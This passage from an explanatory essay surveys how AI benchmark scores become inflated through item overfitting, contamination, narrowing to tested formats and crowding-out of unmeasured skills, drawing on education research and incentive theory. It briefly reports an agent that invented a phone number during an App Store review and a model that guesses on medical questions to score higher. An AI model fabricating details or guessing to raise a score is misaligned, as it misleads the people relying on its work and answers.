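By the late 2010s, researchers had spent years choosing image classifiers by their scores on the same few test sets. To test whether those scores held on new images, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test sets and 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set.

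The pattern across models didn't fit severe overfitting, although the fall in accuracy looked like it. If years of selection had inflated scores, the newest and best models should have had the most inflated scores and lost the most accuracy on the new images. Instead, models with higher accuracy on the old images had an even larger lead on the new ones. The paper attributed the fall to the new images being slightly harder. In the formula, m was large but Dm was not positive.

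Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions, provided another test. Entrants can repeatedly check their work against one set of data, which determines a public ranking, while a separate set they never see determines the final result. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared scores on the two sets across more than 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

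The size of the test set explains some of this. The ImageNet set that most researchers used has 50,000 images, so the best of 20 equally accurate models would gain less than half a percentage point by luck. Models also tend to make mistakes on the same images, which further limits that gain. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania et al., 2019) found that ImageNet models agreed with each other much more than their accuracy alone would predict. But these results are only weakly reassuring about language models, whose benchmarks can be a hundred times smaller and whose training data may contain the answers.

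To test for item overfitting, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write GSM1k, a set of new problems matched to GSM8K, a popular benchmark of primary-school arithmetic word problems. The revised version of *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* reports drops of up to 8 points on the new problems. Some model families scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K at almost every size, while the leading models of the time showed little sign of overfitting. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests that exposure to the benchmark was partly responsible.

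### Newer models and newer checks

The strongest recent evidence comes from *VeRA* (2026), which gave 16 models existing mathematics problems with new numbers. Accuracy fell substantially only on hard, widely circulated problems from AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students. It fell by just 1 point on the control, Beyond-AIME, a benchmark of similar difficulty that far fewer people use. The drop on AIME was 13.2 points larger (interval 9.9 to 16.4), and all 16 models showed it. Both sets of problems went through the same process, so harder numbers probably don't explain the difference.

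The result doesn't show how the models came to fit those problems. One year's AIME has only 30 problems, so repeated selection could produce a gap this large under the most favourable assumptions. Exposure to the problems is a more likely explanation, because they circulate widely and the models' scores fell so consistently.

Inflated scores can still put models in the right order. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared the results of 47 public models on original and reworded versions of four benchmarks. The rankings from the two versions had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved by more than 3 places. A ranking based on newly written items was also close to the original, with a correlation of 0.972. The largest single discrepancy was 16.4 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K.

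If every model gains about the same amount from leaks, their ranking stays the same. But the 47 models come from families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, which are now several generations old. The models also differ widely in ability, which makes a high correlation easy to achieve. A buyer choosing between two models a point apart can still pick the wrong one.

A smaller study shows how hard it is to interpret a single drop. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) reworded 100 questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and found that six models lost 5.1 points on average. Llama-3.3-70B lost 13.6, but GPT-4o gained 8.9. The average drop is weak evidence of memorisation because GPT-4o wrote the new versions and the study had no uncontaminated model to show whether rewording made the questions harder. The effect of rewording can be large.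 On HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, Xiao and Cheng found that uncontaminated models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded items.

### Paraphrases, translations and new numbers

An altered test question in the training data may leak the answer to the original. An altered copy and an exact copy are treated the same way when deciding whether a gain is item overfitting. Evaluators can also use altered questions as fresh items to check for item overfitting, but this works only if the questions are really new.

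Paraphrasing test questions often fails to expose item overfitting. Some of the models in Xiao and Cheng's data were deliberately trained on reworded test questions. The usual check, which looks for better results on the original wording than on the paraphrase, missed this. Relative to an uncontaminated model, these models did 9.1 points worse on the originals. Comparing the paraphrases with newly written questions revealed an advantage of 33.4 points. In the MATH experiment, by contrast, rewording alone eliminated the gain because the models had memorised exact text. A lower score on paraphrases can reveal item overfitting if the rewording isn't harder, but a stable score doesn't rule it out.

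Models can also learn benchmark answers from translations. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Yao and colleagues trained models further on translations of English benchmarks. The models' scores on the English originals improved, although a search for matching text would not have detected the leak. If such a model does no better on new English questions, it has overfitted to the benchmark items by learning their answers without the English wording. For the same reason, translating an old benchmark doesn't make its questions new.

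Changing a problem's numbers is a stricter check because a memorised answer will then be wrong. But a model that had learned a separate procedure for each of a benchmark's 500 problems could solve them all with new numbers and still fail on a 501st. That is still item overfitting if the benchmark is meant to represent problems of that general kind, so the drop that *VeRA* measured may understate the overfitting. If the benchmark is defined as a list of templates, as some computer-generated arithmetic tests are, new numbers do produce new items.

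A published discussion can leak an answer without quoting the question. A model trained on a blog post that explains why the answer to a particular problem is 42 may get that problem right without improving on any others. But if the post includes a method that works on new problems, the model has gained real ability, though perhaps only on that type of problem.

Models may also get less direct help from training on the papers behind a question. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) tested models on mathematics and physics papers published before and after the end of the models' training data. When the questions were sentences from the abstracts with words missing, three models did 0.7 to 2.3 points worse on the later papers. On 1,643 questions that a language model wrote from theorems in such papers, eight models did slightly better on the later ones. Training on a paper seems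 to have helped mainly when the question repeated its text. Using publication dates to detect a leak can therefore give opposite results depending on how the questions are written.

Training on the test items can also produce a gain that isn't item overfitting. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on exact copies of half the items in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. Accuracy rose by 17 points on that half and by 9 on the half it hadn't seen. Because the split was random, about 8 of the 17 points were item overfitting, and the other 9 were improvement on that kind of exercise. On MuSR, a set of long reasoning problems, both halves improved by about 20 points, so hardly any of the gain was item overfitting.

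Memorising gradually becomes narrowing as the gain extends to questions the model has never seen. The two are hard to separate because questions in the same benchmark can be very similar. Bordt's team examined the commonly used benchmarks and found that all of them contained near-duplicates or questions that gave away the answer to another. Some of the 9-point gain on the unseen half of MBPP could therefore come from memorising similar exercises, and the gain might be smaller on new exercises written by different people.

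## Dimensional narrowing, or real gains on the tested part only

A gain reflects dimensional narrowing if it holds on new items of the same kind but fades on target items that differ from these in topic, format or setting. The first condition distinguishes it from item overfitting, where the gain doesn't carry over to new items.

A coding assistant that has practised on short Python bugs may keep some of its gain on other tasks, depending on how different they are from the practised ones. The topic changes if the mistake is in a database query, and the format changes if the assistant has to explain a bug to a colleague instead of correcting it. The setting changes if the fault is somewhere in a company's 200,000 lines of code and was reported by a customer who doesn't know what went wrong.

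A benchmark's name is a poor guide to the abilities it tests. In *Benchmark Profiling*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,000 questions for each of ten abilities, such as deduction or recalling facts. They found the model parameters that mattered most for each ability, set them to zero (about 1% of the parameters in certain layers), and measured how far the model's benchmark scores fell. LogiQA, which is used to test logical reasoning, depended most on reasoning about time and everyday causes, and only moderately on deduction. The exact profiles are tentative, because removing parameters can damage more than one ability, but a developer who raises a model's score on a "logic" benchmark may not have improved its deduction much.

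### How practice narrows a gain

Language models first learn to predict text, but people judge them on questions and tasks. Adapting their training to those uses is ordinary engineering. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) describe several ways of doing this, none of which they consider malpractice. Qwen's developers included examples of instructions and answers in the model's initial training. The StableLM 2 team rewrote some of its training data to look more like question answering.

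A benchmark can also influence training without anyone writing data to match it. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their mix of training text partly by comparing the benchmark scores that different mixes produced. If a mix with more exam-style text raises the score on a multiple-choice test by 2 points, the team reasonably keeps it. After many such choices, the training text suits the test, even if it contains none of the test's questions.

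Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from automatic marks, makes training even more like testing. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, point out that anything precise enough to be a benchmark is also precise enough to train on. Harbor, a leading platform for running evaluations, is also a platform for this kind of training. A developer can keep every test item secret and still train on thousands of tasks with the same tools, style of instruction and kind of marking as the test.

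### Predictable questions in schools

Teachers can narrow a gain in the same way if they know roughly what the next test will contain. *"Teaching to the Test" in the NCLB Era* (Jennings and Bearak, 2014) examined item-level results from mathematics and English tests in three American states. The tests predictably emphasised some state standards and consistently left out others, and a few standards typically accounted for a large share of the points.

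Pupils did better on items that tested standards that had made up more of the test in earlier years. Jennings and Bearak took this as a sign that teachers had focused their lessons on the predictable content. Extra lessons on those standards would produce this pattern even on new questions, while remembering old answers would not.

The evidence is indirect, because test results don't show what happened in the classroom. A standard that is tested often may also be easier to teach, or important enough that good teachers would spend more time on it even without a test. And a difference between two topics in one year doesn't show that one improved more than the other. The study shows that pupils did better on the standards that were tested more often, as we would expect if teaching had narrowed. To show that the test caused this, researchers would need to compare these results with those from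 schools under less pressure, or from before the pressure began.

### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could study the effect of practice more directly, because researchers can give a language model more practice. They tested 56 base models, ranging from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K, and divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. Around then, developers began to report methods that could amount to practice for the test.

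Newer models often have more computing power behind them, so the team compared models at equal training compute. They estimated compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, and fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is training compute and r is the score from random guessing. Models trained with less compute than the threshold c only guess. Above c, accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute at the rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage in accuracy at equal compute. θ was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

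The team then fine-tuned every model, training it further on a smaller set of examples. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks' training sets, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. Older models improved much more than newer ones, and some that had scored no better than guessing made double-digit gains. The newer models' advantage shrank to a statistically insignificant half a point on each benchmark.

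Accuracy still rose steadily with compute after heavy fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning had not simply pushed all the models to the same score. The difference between older and newer models on MMLU was still half a point when the team chose the best learning rate for the newer ones, which suggests that the settings had not favoured the older models. The team also recreated the original pattern by fine-tuning some of the older models, which then scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K than the same models without fine-tuning. Once both groups were then fine-tuned, the difference fell to 0.6 points.

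### The same questions in another format

These results show that practice matters, but not whether the newer models had learned more facts or only become better at taking the test. In the usual MMLU format, the model sees four answers and picks one. In a cloze evaluation, the model sees only the question, and the evaluator checks which of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Both formats use the same questions and require the same knowledge.

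On MMLU in its usual multiple-choice format, newer models led by 7 points at equal compute. In the cloze format, the difference was under 1 point and not significant. HellaSwag and ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, normally use the cloze format. Newer models had no significant advantage on either in that format, but they led by 11 points on HellaSwag and 12 on ARC when the team rewrote the questions as multiple choice. Fine-tuning every model on multiple-choice questions reduced both leads to about 1 point.

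This is strong evidence of narrowing by format. Leaked MMLU questions can't easily explain why the same models also outperform others on ARC and HellaSwag once the answers are listed. The skill carries over to new multiple-choice questions, so it passes the first test, but it fades when the options are removed. If the target is knowledge, skill with the format has a test weight but no inference weight, and most of the newer models' lead on MMLU is inflation.

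The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because training on hundreds of thousands of mathematics examples may teach a model mathematics as well as how to set out an answer. The newer models may have been better at word problems because they had trained on more of them, until the older models caught up through further training. That would be narrowing only if the advantage didn't extend to other mathematics, and we can't tell whether it did by giving the models equal practice on one kind of problem.

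### Model families and sudden abilities

Unequal practice can also make one family of models look better than another. The team compared Qwen 1.5 with Llama 2, which was trained mostly on web text, and with Pythia, whose curated training text probably contained little that resembled the tests. Before the models received the same fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 was the best family at any given amount of compute, and Pythia did no better than chance at any size. Afterward, all three followed nearly the same line.

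Adjusting for practice also shrank the apparent improvement over time. The team compared the best scores at each level of compute before and after November 2023, and the improvement was five to six times smaller after the adjustment. That doesn't mean that AI stopped improving, because the comparison is per unit of compute and later models used more of it. Smaller models can also be useful progress. Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B for similar training compute, and it is much cheaper to run.

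The adjustment also changed the evidence on emergence, the pattern in which models seem to have no ability at a task until they reach a certain size and then improve sharply. Among the older models, MMLU scores began to rise above chance at around 10²² calculations, the scale of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model. After practice on 64,000 examples, scores began to rise at about 6 × 10²⁰, the scale of the 410-million-parameter model. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation in scores before the practice and 95% after it.

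The jump on MMLU remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the Brier score, which gives credit for moving probability towards the right answer. This is evidence against other researchers' suggestion that emergence comes from scoring answers as right or wrong, which misses small improvements. The smaller models seem to have had some of the relevant knowledge already, but couldn't show it in a multiple-choice test. A model's score can therefore understate or overstate its ability, depending on how familiar the format is.

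Giving models equal practice makes a comparison between them fairer, but it doesn't make the test broader. The comparison also measures what a model can do after extra training, which may differ from what people get when they use it without that training. All 56 models in the study date from before mid-2024, and the large effects come from a period when some developers had adopted these methods and others hadn't.

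### How far duplicates spread

Spiesberger and colleagues also searched Olmo 3's training data for text that prepares a model for a benchmark without copying its items. They define a semantic duplicate as a training example that shares a test item's logic, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. For example, one MBPP task is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contains a function that does the same thing with different code and variable names.

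The team found at least one such duplicate for every MBPP problem and for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces test set of competitive programming tasks. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. It's hard to call this cheating, since anyone who collects text about basic Python will collect functions that flatten lists.

The team distinguished three ways in which training on duplicates can help. A model may improve on an item because it saw a semantic duplicate of that item, exact copies of other items in the benchmark, or semantic duplicates of those other items. To separate these effects, the team trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of each benchmark, then tested it on the original items of both halves and on a related benchmark. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were as follows:

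| Benchmark and training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | +21.9 | +21.3 | −0.6 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates (three versions) | +19.7 to +21.5 | +20.0 to +21.9 | 0 to +1.5 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | +11.5 | +6.5 | −0.6 |
| ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates (four versions) | −8.9 to +2.3 | −8.5 to −0.1 | −0.8 to +0.6 |
| MBPP, exact copies | +16.6 | +2.4 | −6.1 |
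| MBPP, semantic duplicates | +8.7 | +7.2 | +11.7 |

MuSR comes closest to pure narrowing. Its murder mysteries are long stories that a language model wrote from a plan, with two suspects and facts about means, motive and opportunity. A model that learns to look for those facts can solve new mysteries built the same way. The gain didn't appear on True Detective, a separate set of detective puzzles. Training on texts that resembled MuSR items without duplicating them made little difference either.

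True Detective is a weak check, however, as Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge. Olmo 3 scored 28% on it, against about 24% for guessing, so the puzzles may be too hard to show a moderate improvement in reasoning. The margin of error is also wide. If we treat the scores before and after training as independent, the results are compatible with a real gain of up to about 10 points.

On MBPP, exact copies mostly produced item overfitting. About 14 of the 17 points gained on the seen half did not appear on the unseen half. (The paper's introduction gives the figures 17 and 9 together, but the 9 is the gain from semantic duplicates on the seen half, not the gain from exact copies on the unseen half.) Semantic duplicates helped both halves about equally, and accuracy on HumanEval, another set of short Python exercises, rose by 12 points. That gain went beyond the benchmark, but HumanEval is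 close to MBPP, so the gain is not evidence of improvement at designing software or reviewing a colleague's work.

The ZebraLogic results show that practice on similar material can fail to help at all. Training on semantic duplicates of its logic puzzles hardly helped, and training on the most heavily altered version made the model worse. But ZebraLogic had already leaked into Olmo 3's training data, so the model had been trained on many of the puzzles in the supposedly unseen half.

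The training examples also included reasoning written by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5. Some of the gain therefore came from training on a better solver's approach to this type of problem, and using a better teacher on MuSR made the gain larger. This makes the improvement on the tested part more genuine but doesn't extend it beyond that part.

### A smaller dose

Half of a benchmark is a lot of practice, so the team also tested an amount that might occur by accident. They looked at the 0.1% of training examples most similar to each MBPP item and found that about 40% of these were semantic duplicates, or 4 per 10,000 training examples (0.4 × 0.001). They then mixed MuSR duplicates into ordinary training data at this rate and trained three base models for ten passes through the data.

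The three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR items than models trained on clean data. Part of Olmo 3's 11-point advantage arose because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% after five passes to 51.0% after ten. Against the clean model's earlier score, the advantage would be about 5 points. The results for the two Qwen models are firmer, with a clear advantage after five passes.

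The team took the duplicate rate from basic Python exercises, which are very common on the web. They found no semantic duplicates of MuSR in the Olmo 3 data they searched, so the true rate for that benchmark may be close to zero. They added four duplicates for each of 125 items, so murder mysteries made up 5% of the training examples. The experiment shows that a modest share of benchmark-like data can raise scores on new items, but it doesn't measure how often that happens to an unusual benchmark.

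### The case against widespread narrowing

If developers mainly improve their models on the benchmarks they advertise, those models should look less capable on other benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) tested this with data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The paper combines each model's scores on many benchmarks into one capability number, and rates each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

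The team divided benchmarks released since 2024 into 9 that were "optimized-for" and 10 that were not. They estimated each model's capability separately from the two groups, using one benchmark at a time as a shared anchor to put both estimates on the same scale. On average, the estimates from the optimised group were 0.12 units higher. The team equates this to a sixth of a year's progress, which is consistent with the faster pace of 0.69 units a year they find after April 2024. At 0.55 units a year, it is just over a fifth.

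To see whether chance could explain the gap, the team repeatedly divided the benchmarks at random. The probability of a gap as large as the observed one ranged from 10% to 37% depending on the anchor, and averaged 22%. The team found no statistically significant evidence that developers were optimising for benchmarks or reporting scores selectively.

This is a serious problem for the view that most benchmark progress is narrow, because a large gap that differed between models should have been visible. The single capability number also predicted scores well on most benchmarks with plenty of data, including some that no major developer had reported. Models that did well on one benchmark generally did well on others, though there were exceptions. Claude models, for example, did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a test involving images.

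The average probability of 22% allows a rough estimate of how large an effect the test could have missed. Assuming random gaps follow a bell curve centred on zero, their standard deviation is about 0.10 units if the test counted gaps in either direction, or 0.16 if it counted only gaps favouring the optimised group. The observed gap would have had to reach 0.19 to 0.26 units to be significant at the usual 5% level. A real difference would have had to be 0.27 to 0.39 units, or six to eight months of progress, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The test would have missed a difference worth four months more often than not.

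The definition of "optimized-for" makes a real effect harder to find. A benchmark counted as optimized-for if any of eight developers had publicly reported a score on it even once, but a single report doesn't mean that anyone trained for it. Developers may also have trained for benchmarks they never reported. If they trained for 7 of the 9 benchmarks classed as optimized-for and 3 of the 10 others, the measured gap would be slightly less than half the true effect of optimisation. The team also left out systems built for a particular benchmark, such as many of the specialised agents for SWE-bench Verified. That makes sense for estimating general capability, but it removes some of the most likely examples of narrowing.

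Another problem is that the comparison can detect only optimisation that helps some models more than others. If optimisation raised every model's results on a benchmark by the same amount, the equation would give the benchmark a lower difficulty, and the models' estimated capabilities would hardly change. This may partly reconcile the comparison with the large effects that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found at a time when developers differed in how much they trained for the test. If all developers now train for it, the differences between models could disappear while the inflation remains.

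Both groups in Ho and colleagues' study also consist of benchmarks. If training improves models at tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, scores may rise in both groups and still overstate progress at messier work. Evidence from outside benchmarks is mixed. Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to develop an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded with one avoidable human intervention, but it invented a phone number for the review process. One success doesn't show how reliable such agents are, but it is evidence against the idea that models can only do what looks like a benchmark. The same researchers note that benchmarks can also understate ability, for example when an agent fails because of a rate limit.

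### Who can live with a narrow gain

A company that only wants short Python functions has little reason to worry about narrowing on MBPP. For some tasks, such as labelling legal documents, a specialist model can even be the better choice.

The company needs to know how it will use the model. Suppose it is choosing between Qwen 1.5 and Llama 2 models trained with the same amount of compute. If it wants a base model to answer multiple-choice questions without further training, Qwen's higher score is a good reason to choose it. If it plans to train the model further on thousands of its own examples, the advantage may disappear, and price or licensing could matter more. The score is accurate in both cases, but the company should pay extra for it only in the first case.

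Spiesberger and colleagues discuss the objection that narrowing doesn't matter for AI in general, because developers can bring every common task into the training data and no longer need models that cope with unfamiliar ones. Enough narrow gains would then add up to a broadly useful system. This may accurately describe how models become useful at common office work. It is less convincing for rare tasks, or for tasks that change after training, because nobody has prepared training examples for them.

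It also doesn't help people who use a benchmark to judge abilities it doesn't test. The cloze results suggest that models now get hardly any more knowledge out of the same training effort, but a forecaster who sees MMLU scores rise by 7 points at equal compute may conclude otherwise.

A narrow gain can even make a model less useful in the subject the benchmark tests. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a model that answers every medical question, even when its answer is only a guess. Guessing raises its accuracy on a multiple-choice test, where a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank one. But a doctor asking about a patient would be better off with "I don't know" than with a guess.

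## Crowding-out, or losses in what is not measured

Crowding-out, the last term in the formula, is how far unmeasured abilities fall short of what they would have been without the pressure to raise the score. It can therefore occur even when an ability improves, as in the worked example. An ability can also get worse without crowding-out, for example if programmers move to a new language that no coding assistant has learned. The assistants' code reviews then become less useful whether or not anyone is trying to raise a bug-fixing score.

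### How a shortfall arises

A developer may move people, money or computing time to the measured skill. The other skills then stay roughly where they were, when they would otherwise have improved.

Later training may also overwrite what a model learned earlier. A neural network's skills share the same parameters, so an adjustment that improves bug fixing can damage code review. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. It can make a skill worse than it was before the later training, even if the developer has unlimited staff and computing power.

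Finally, a team may choose among candidate versions by one score. Suppose 20 candidates vary independently in bug fixing and reviewing, with a standard deviation of 2 points on each, and the team can measure both skills exactly. If it picks the best bug fixer, that version will on average be 3.7 points above the typical candidate at bug fixing and no better than typical at reviewing. If it picks the version with the highest average of the two skills, that version will on average be about 2.6 points above typical at each. Choosing by bug fixing alone therefore gives up about 2.6 points of reviewing, even if the team moves no engineers and retrains no model. If good bug fixers tend to be poor reviewers, with a correlation of −0.5, the best bug fixer will on average be 1.9 points below typical at reviewing.

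### A bonus for one of two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) is the source of the economic theory of how people move effort between tasks. One of its examples is the dispute over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication to teach the basic skills on standardised tests. Koretz compares score inflation from reallocation to the problem in this theory, where employers can measure only part of what they want from their staff.

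In the simplest version of the model, a teacher puts an amount of effort t1 into basic skills and t2 into thinking skills. The employer can't observe either amount. It sees only a test result, which equals t1 plus random error, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each point. The teacher bears a personal cost that depends on both amounts. (The model assumes that teachers like their work enough to teach some thinking skills without a bonus.)

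The teacher adds effort on basic skills (t1) until the burden of one more unit equals the bonus it earns. Effort on thinking skills (t2) earns no bonus, so the teacher adds it only until another unit would start to feel like a burden. When the employer raises the bonus, t1 goes up. The effect on t2 depends on whether work on basic skills makes work on thinking skills more or less tiring. If C12 is the amount by which one more unit of t1 raises the burden of an extra unit of t2, and C22 is how quickly that burden rises as t2 increases, then each additional unit of t1 changes t2 by −C12/C22.

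If B1 and B2 are the values to the employer of one more unit of each kind of effort, the best bonus is

α = (B1 − B2 × C12/C22) / (1 + rσ²(C11 − C12²/C22))

The numerator is the value of extra basic skills minus the value of the thinking skills they displace. The denominator reduces the bonus if the test is noisy (σ² is the variance of its error) and the teacher dislikes risk (r). If the test is perfectly accurate, the denominator is 1.

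Suppose the test is perfect, an extra unit of effort on either basic skills or thinking skills is worth 1, and each extra unit on basic skills displaces half a unit on thinking skills. The best bonus is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half of what basic skills are worth. If thinking skills are worth 3, the best bonus is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the employer would do better to penalise good test results, even though it values basic skills. Now suppose both are worth 1 again, but work on basic skills makes thinking skills easier to teach, so that each extra unit on basic skills adds half a unit on thinking skills. The best bonus is then 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, which is more than basic skills are worth by themselves.

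Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a case where it is best to pay no bonus. A homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time, but not how careful or courteous the builder is. The builder is content to work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how those hours are divided, so the homeowner can ask for both speed and care. Any bonus for finishing on time would lead the builder to spend all those hours on speed. If the job is worthless without care, the homeowner should pay a fixed wage, even if the builder is indifferent to risk. This is an argument for weaker incentives as well as better tests.

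The article's evidence concerns how firms pay people, not how much unmeasured work the firms lose. Franchisees of fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King kept at least 90% of their sales revenue after royalties, while managers of chain-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit. The model can explain this difference. A franchisee owns the restaurant and so has a reason to look after its long-term value, which a manager with a large sales bonus might neglect.

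The theory applies most directly to how a developer divides its staff and computing budget. Customers correspond to the employer, and the benchmark corresponds to the test. The theory doesn't cover forgetting, because the loss of a skill in training doesn't result from a decision to put effort elsewhere.

### Two skills and a fixed budget

To see how large the loss can be, suppose a developer splits a fixed budget between a measured skill and an unmeasured one, and both count equally in the target. Each skill gains 10 times the square root of its share of the budget, so each additional increase in a skill's share adds less.

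An even split raises each skill and the target by 10 × √0.5 = 7.07. If the developer puts everything into the measured skill, that skill gains 10, the other gains nothing, and the target gains 5. The score rises by 10, so inflation is 5 points. If the even split is what would have happened without pressure, narrowing accounts for 0.5 × (10 − 7.07) = 1.46 of those points and crowding-out for 0.5 × 7.07 = 3.54.

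Light pressure lowers the target very little. A 60/40 split gives gains of 7.75 in the measured skill and 6.32 in the other, and the target is 0.04 points lower than with an even split. At 80/20 it is 0.36 points lower. But shifting the last tenth of the budget, from 90/10 to 100/0, raises the measured skill by 0.51 points and lowers the other by 3.16.

Pressure can also attract money. Suppose a famous leaderboard leads investors to double the budget, and the developer spends all of it on the measured skill. That skill gains 14.14 and the target gains 7.07. An even split of the original budget would have raised the target by the same amount, so customers are no worse off than they would have been without the leaderboard. An even split of the doubled budget would have gained 10 on each skill. The shortfall in the unmeasured skill is therefore 7.07 if the comparison system has the original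 budget, and 10 if it has the doubled budget. The first comparison shows the effect of having the leaderboard, and the second shows what the same money could have bought.

### When skills share foundations

So far, we have assumed that budget spent on one skill does not improve the other. But practicing the measured skill might teach a model something both skills need. Fixing bugs, for example, may teach it how programs work. Suppose each unit of budget spent on the measured skill improves the unmeasured skill as much as k units spent on it directly, while spending on the unmeasured skill does not improve the measured one. The table shows the gains if k is 0.8.

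| Budget | Measured skill | Unmeasured skill | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing shared, even split | 7.07 | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Nothing shared, all on measured skill | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| k = 0.8, even split | 7.07 | 9.49 | 8.28 |
| k = 0.8, all on measured skill | 10 | 8.94 | 9.47 |

When the two skills share foundations, practicing only the measured skill improves the target more than an even split does, whenever k is above about 0.25. The unmeasured skill still gains slightly less than it would under an even split, 8.94 instead of 9.49. It benefits from the pressure only if k is above 1, meaning that practice on the measured skill helps it more than direct practice does. That could happen if the measured skill has plenty of good training material and the unmeasured one has hardly any.

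Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, apply the multitask model to AI benchmarks and include this kind of overlap. In their version, a laboratory chooses how much to invest in activities such as initial training, supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate supplied answers) and reinforcement learning, each of which can affect several test items. A matrix M combines these effects with the costs of the activities, and its entry for items j and k is large when some activity raises both. If the benchmark gives weight only to item j, performance on item k changes in proportion to that entry. It rises if the entry is positive and falls if the entry is negative, which is crowding-out.

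The disagreement about crowding-out is therefore largely about the signs and sizes of these entries. Haupt and colleagues did not estimate the full matrix, but they used models with 4 billion parameters to estimate the most efficient way to improve performance on each item in a set of common benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning was most efficient for half of the items, reinforcement learning for a third, and initial training for 14%. They conclude that simple averages would encourage laboratories to focus on items that respond to supervised fine-tuning.

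### Pushing an incomplete measure to its limit

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) ask what happens when an optimiser keeps improving a proxy, a stand-in for the full goal that omits some of what people value. Their main example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and overall value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100, a constraint that represents limited attention and screen space. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality.

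Suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, so overall value is 16. As it improves the proxy, it may first reach 5 on all four, which gives the highest possible overall value, 20. If it continues, revenue and engagement end at 7.07 each, diversity and well-being fall to zero, and overall value drops to 14.1. The proxy rises throughout, from 2 to 10 to 14.1. The squares of the four values always add up to 100, as do the squares of the two gains in the two-skill budget.

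The general result holds for any number of attributes and any optimisation method, provided that more of every attribute is better, every attribute uses some of a limited resource, and the optimiser eventually raises the proxy as high as possible. If the process converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its minimum, because otherwise reducing it further would free resources to raise the proxy.

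That minimum might still be acceptable. The paper proves a stronger result under a further condition, roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. For any level of overall value, however low, the optimiser then ends up below it if at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. The further condition holds, for example, if value and resource use are both sums over the attributes, every attribute uses resources at some minimum rate, and the value gained per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows.

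Several of these assumptions are doubtful for benchmarks. The theorem assumes that giving up some of an omitted attribute always frees resources for the proxy, which may not be true of skills with shared foundations. A developer who ruined a model's grasp of English would probably lower its score on mathematics problems written in English. A test score also can't fall without limit, and developers usually stop well before they exhaust every possible gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that small steps improve overall value if the proxy contains the attributes that matter most at that point and the optimiser wastes nothing. The theorem is a good reason not to push one incomplete score indefinitely, but we can't use it to estimate how much damage present leaderboards do.

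### What mathematics training does to other tasks

Experiments on forgetting measure some of this damage directly. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 publicly available models that were good at mathematics. Models trained with reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other skills, while those trained with supervised fine-tuning often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning. But these models also differed in size, design and training data.

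The team therefore trained one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, in several ways on the same mathematics questions. For supervised fine-tuning, a larger model wrote the solutions, and the team kept only those with correct final answers. One version learned from solutions with long reasoning, and another from solutions without it. For reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions and received a reward for correct answers.

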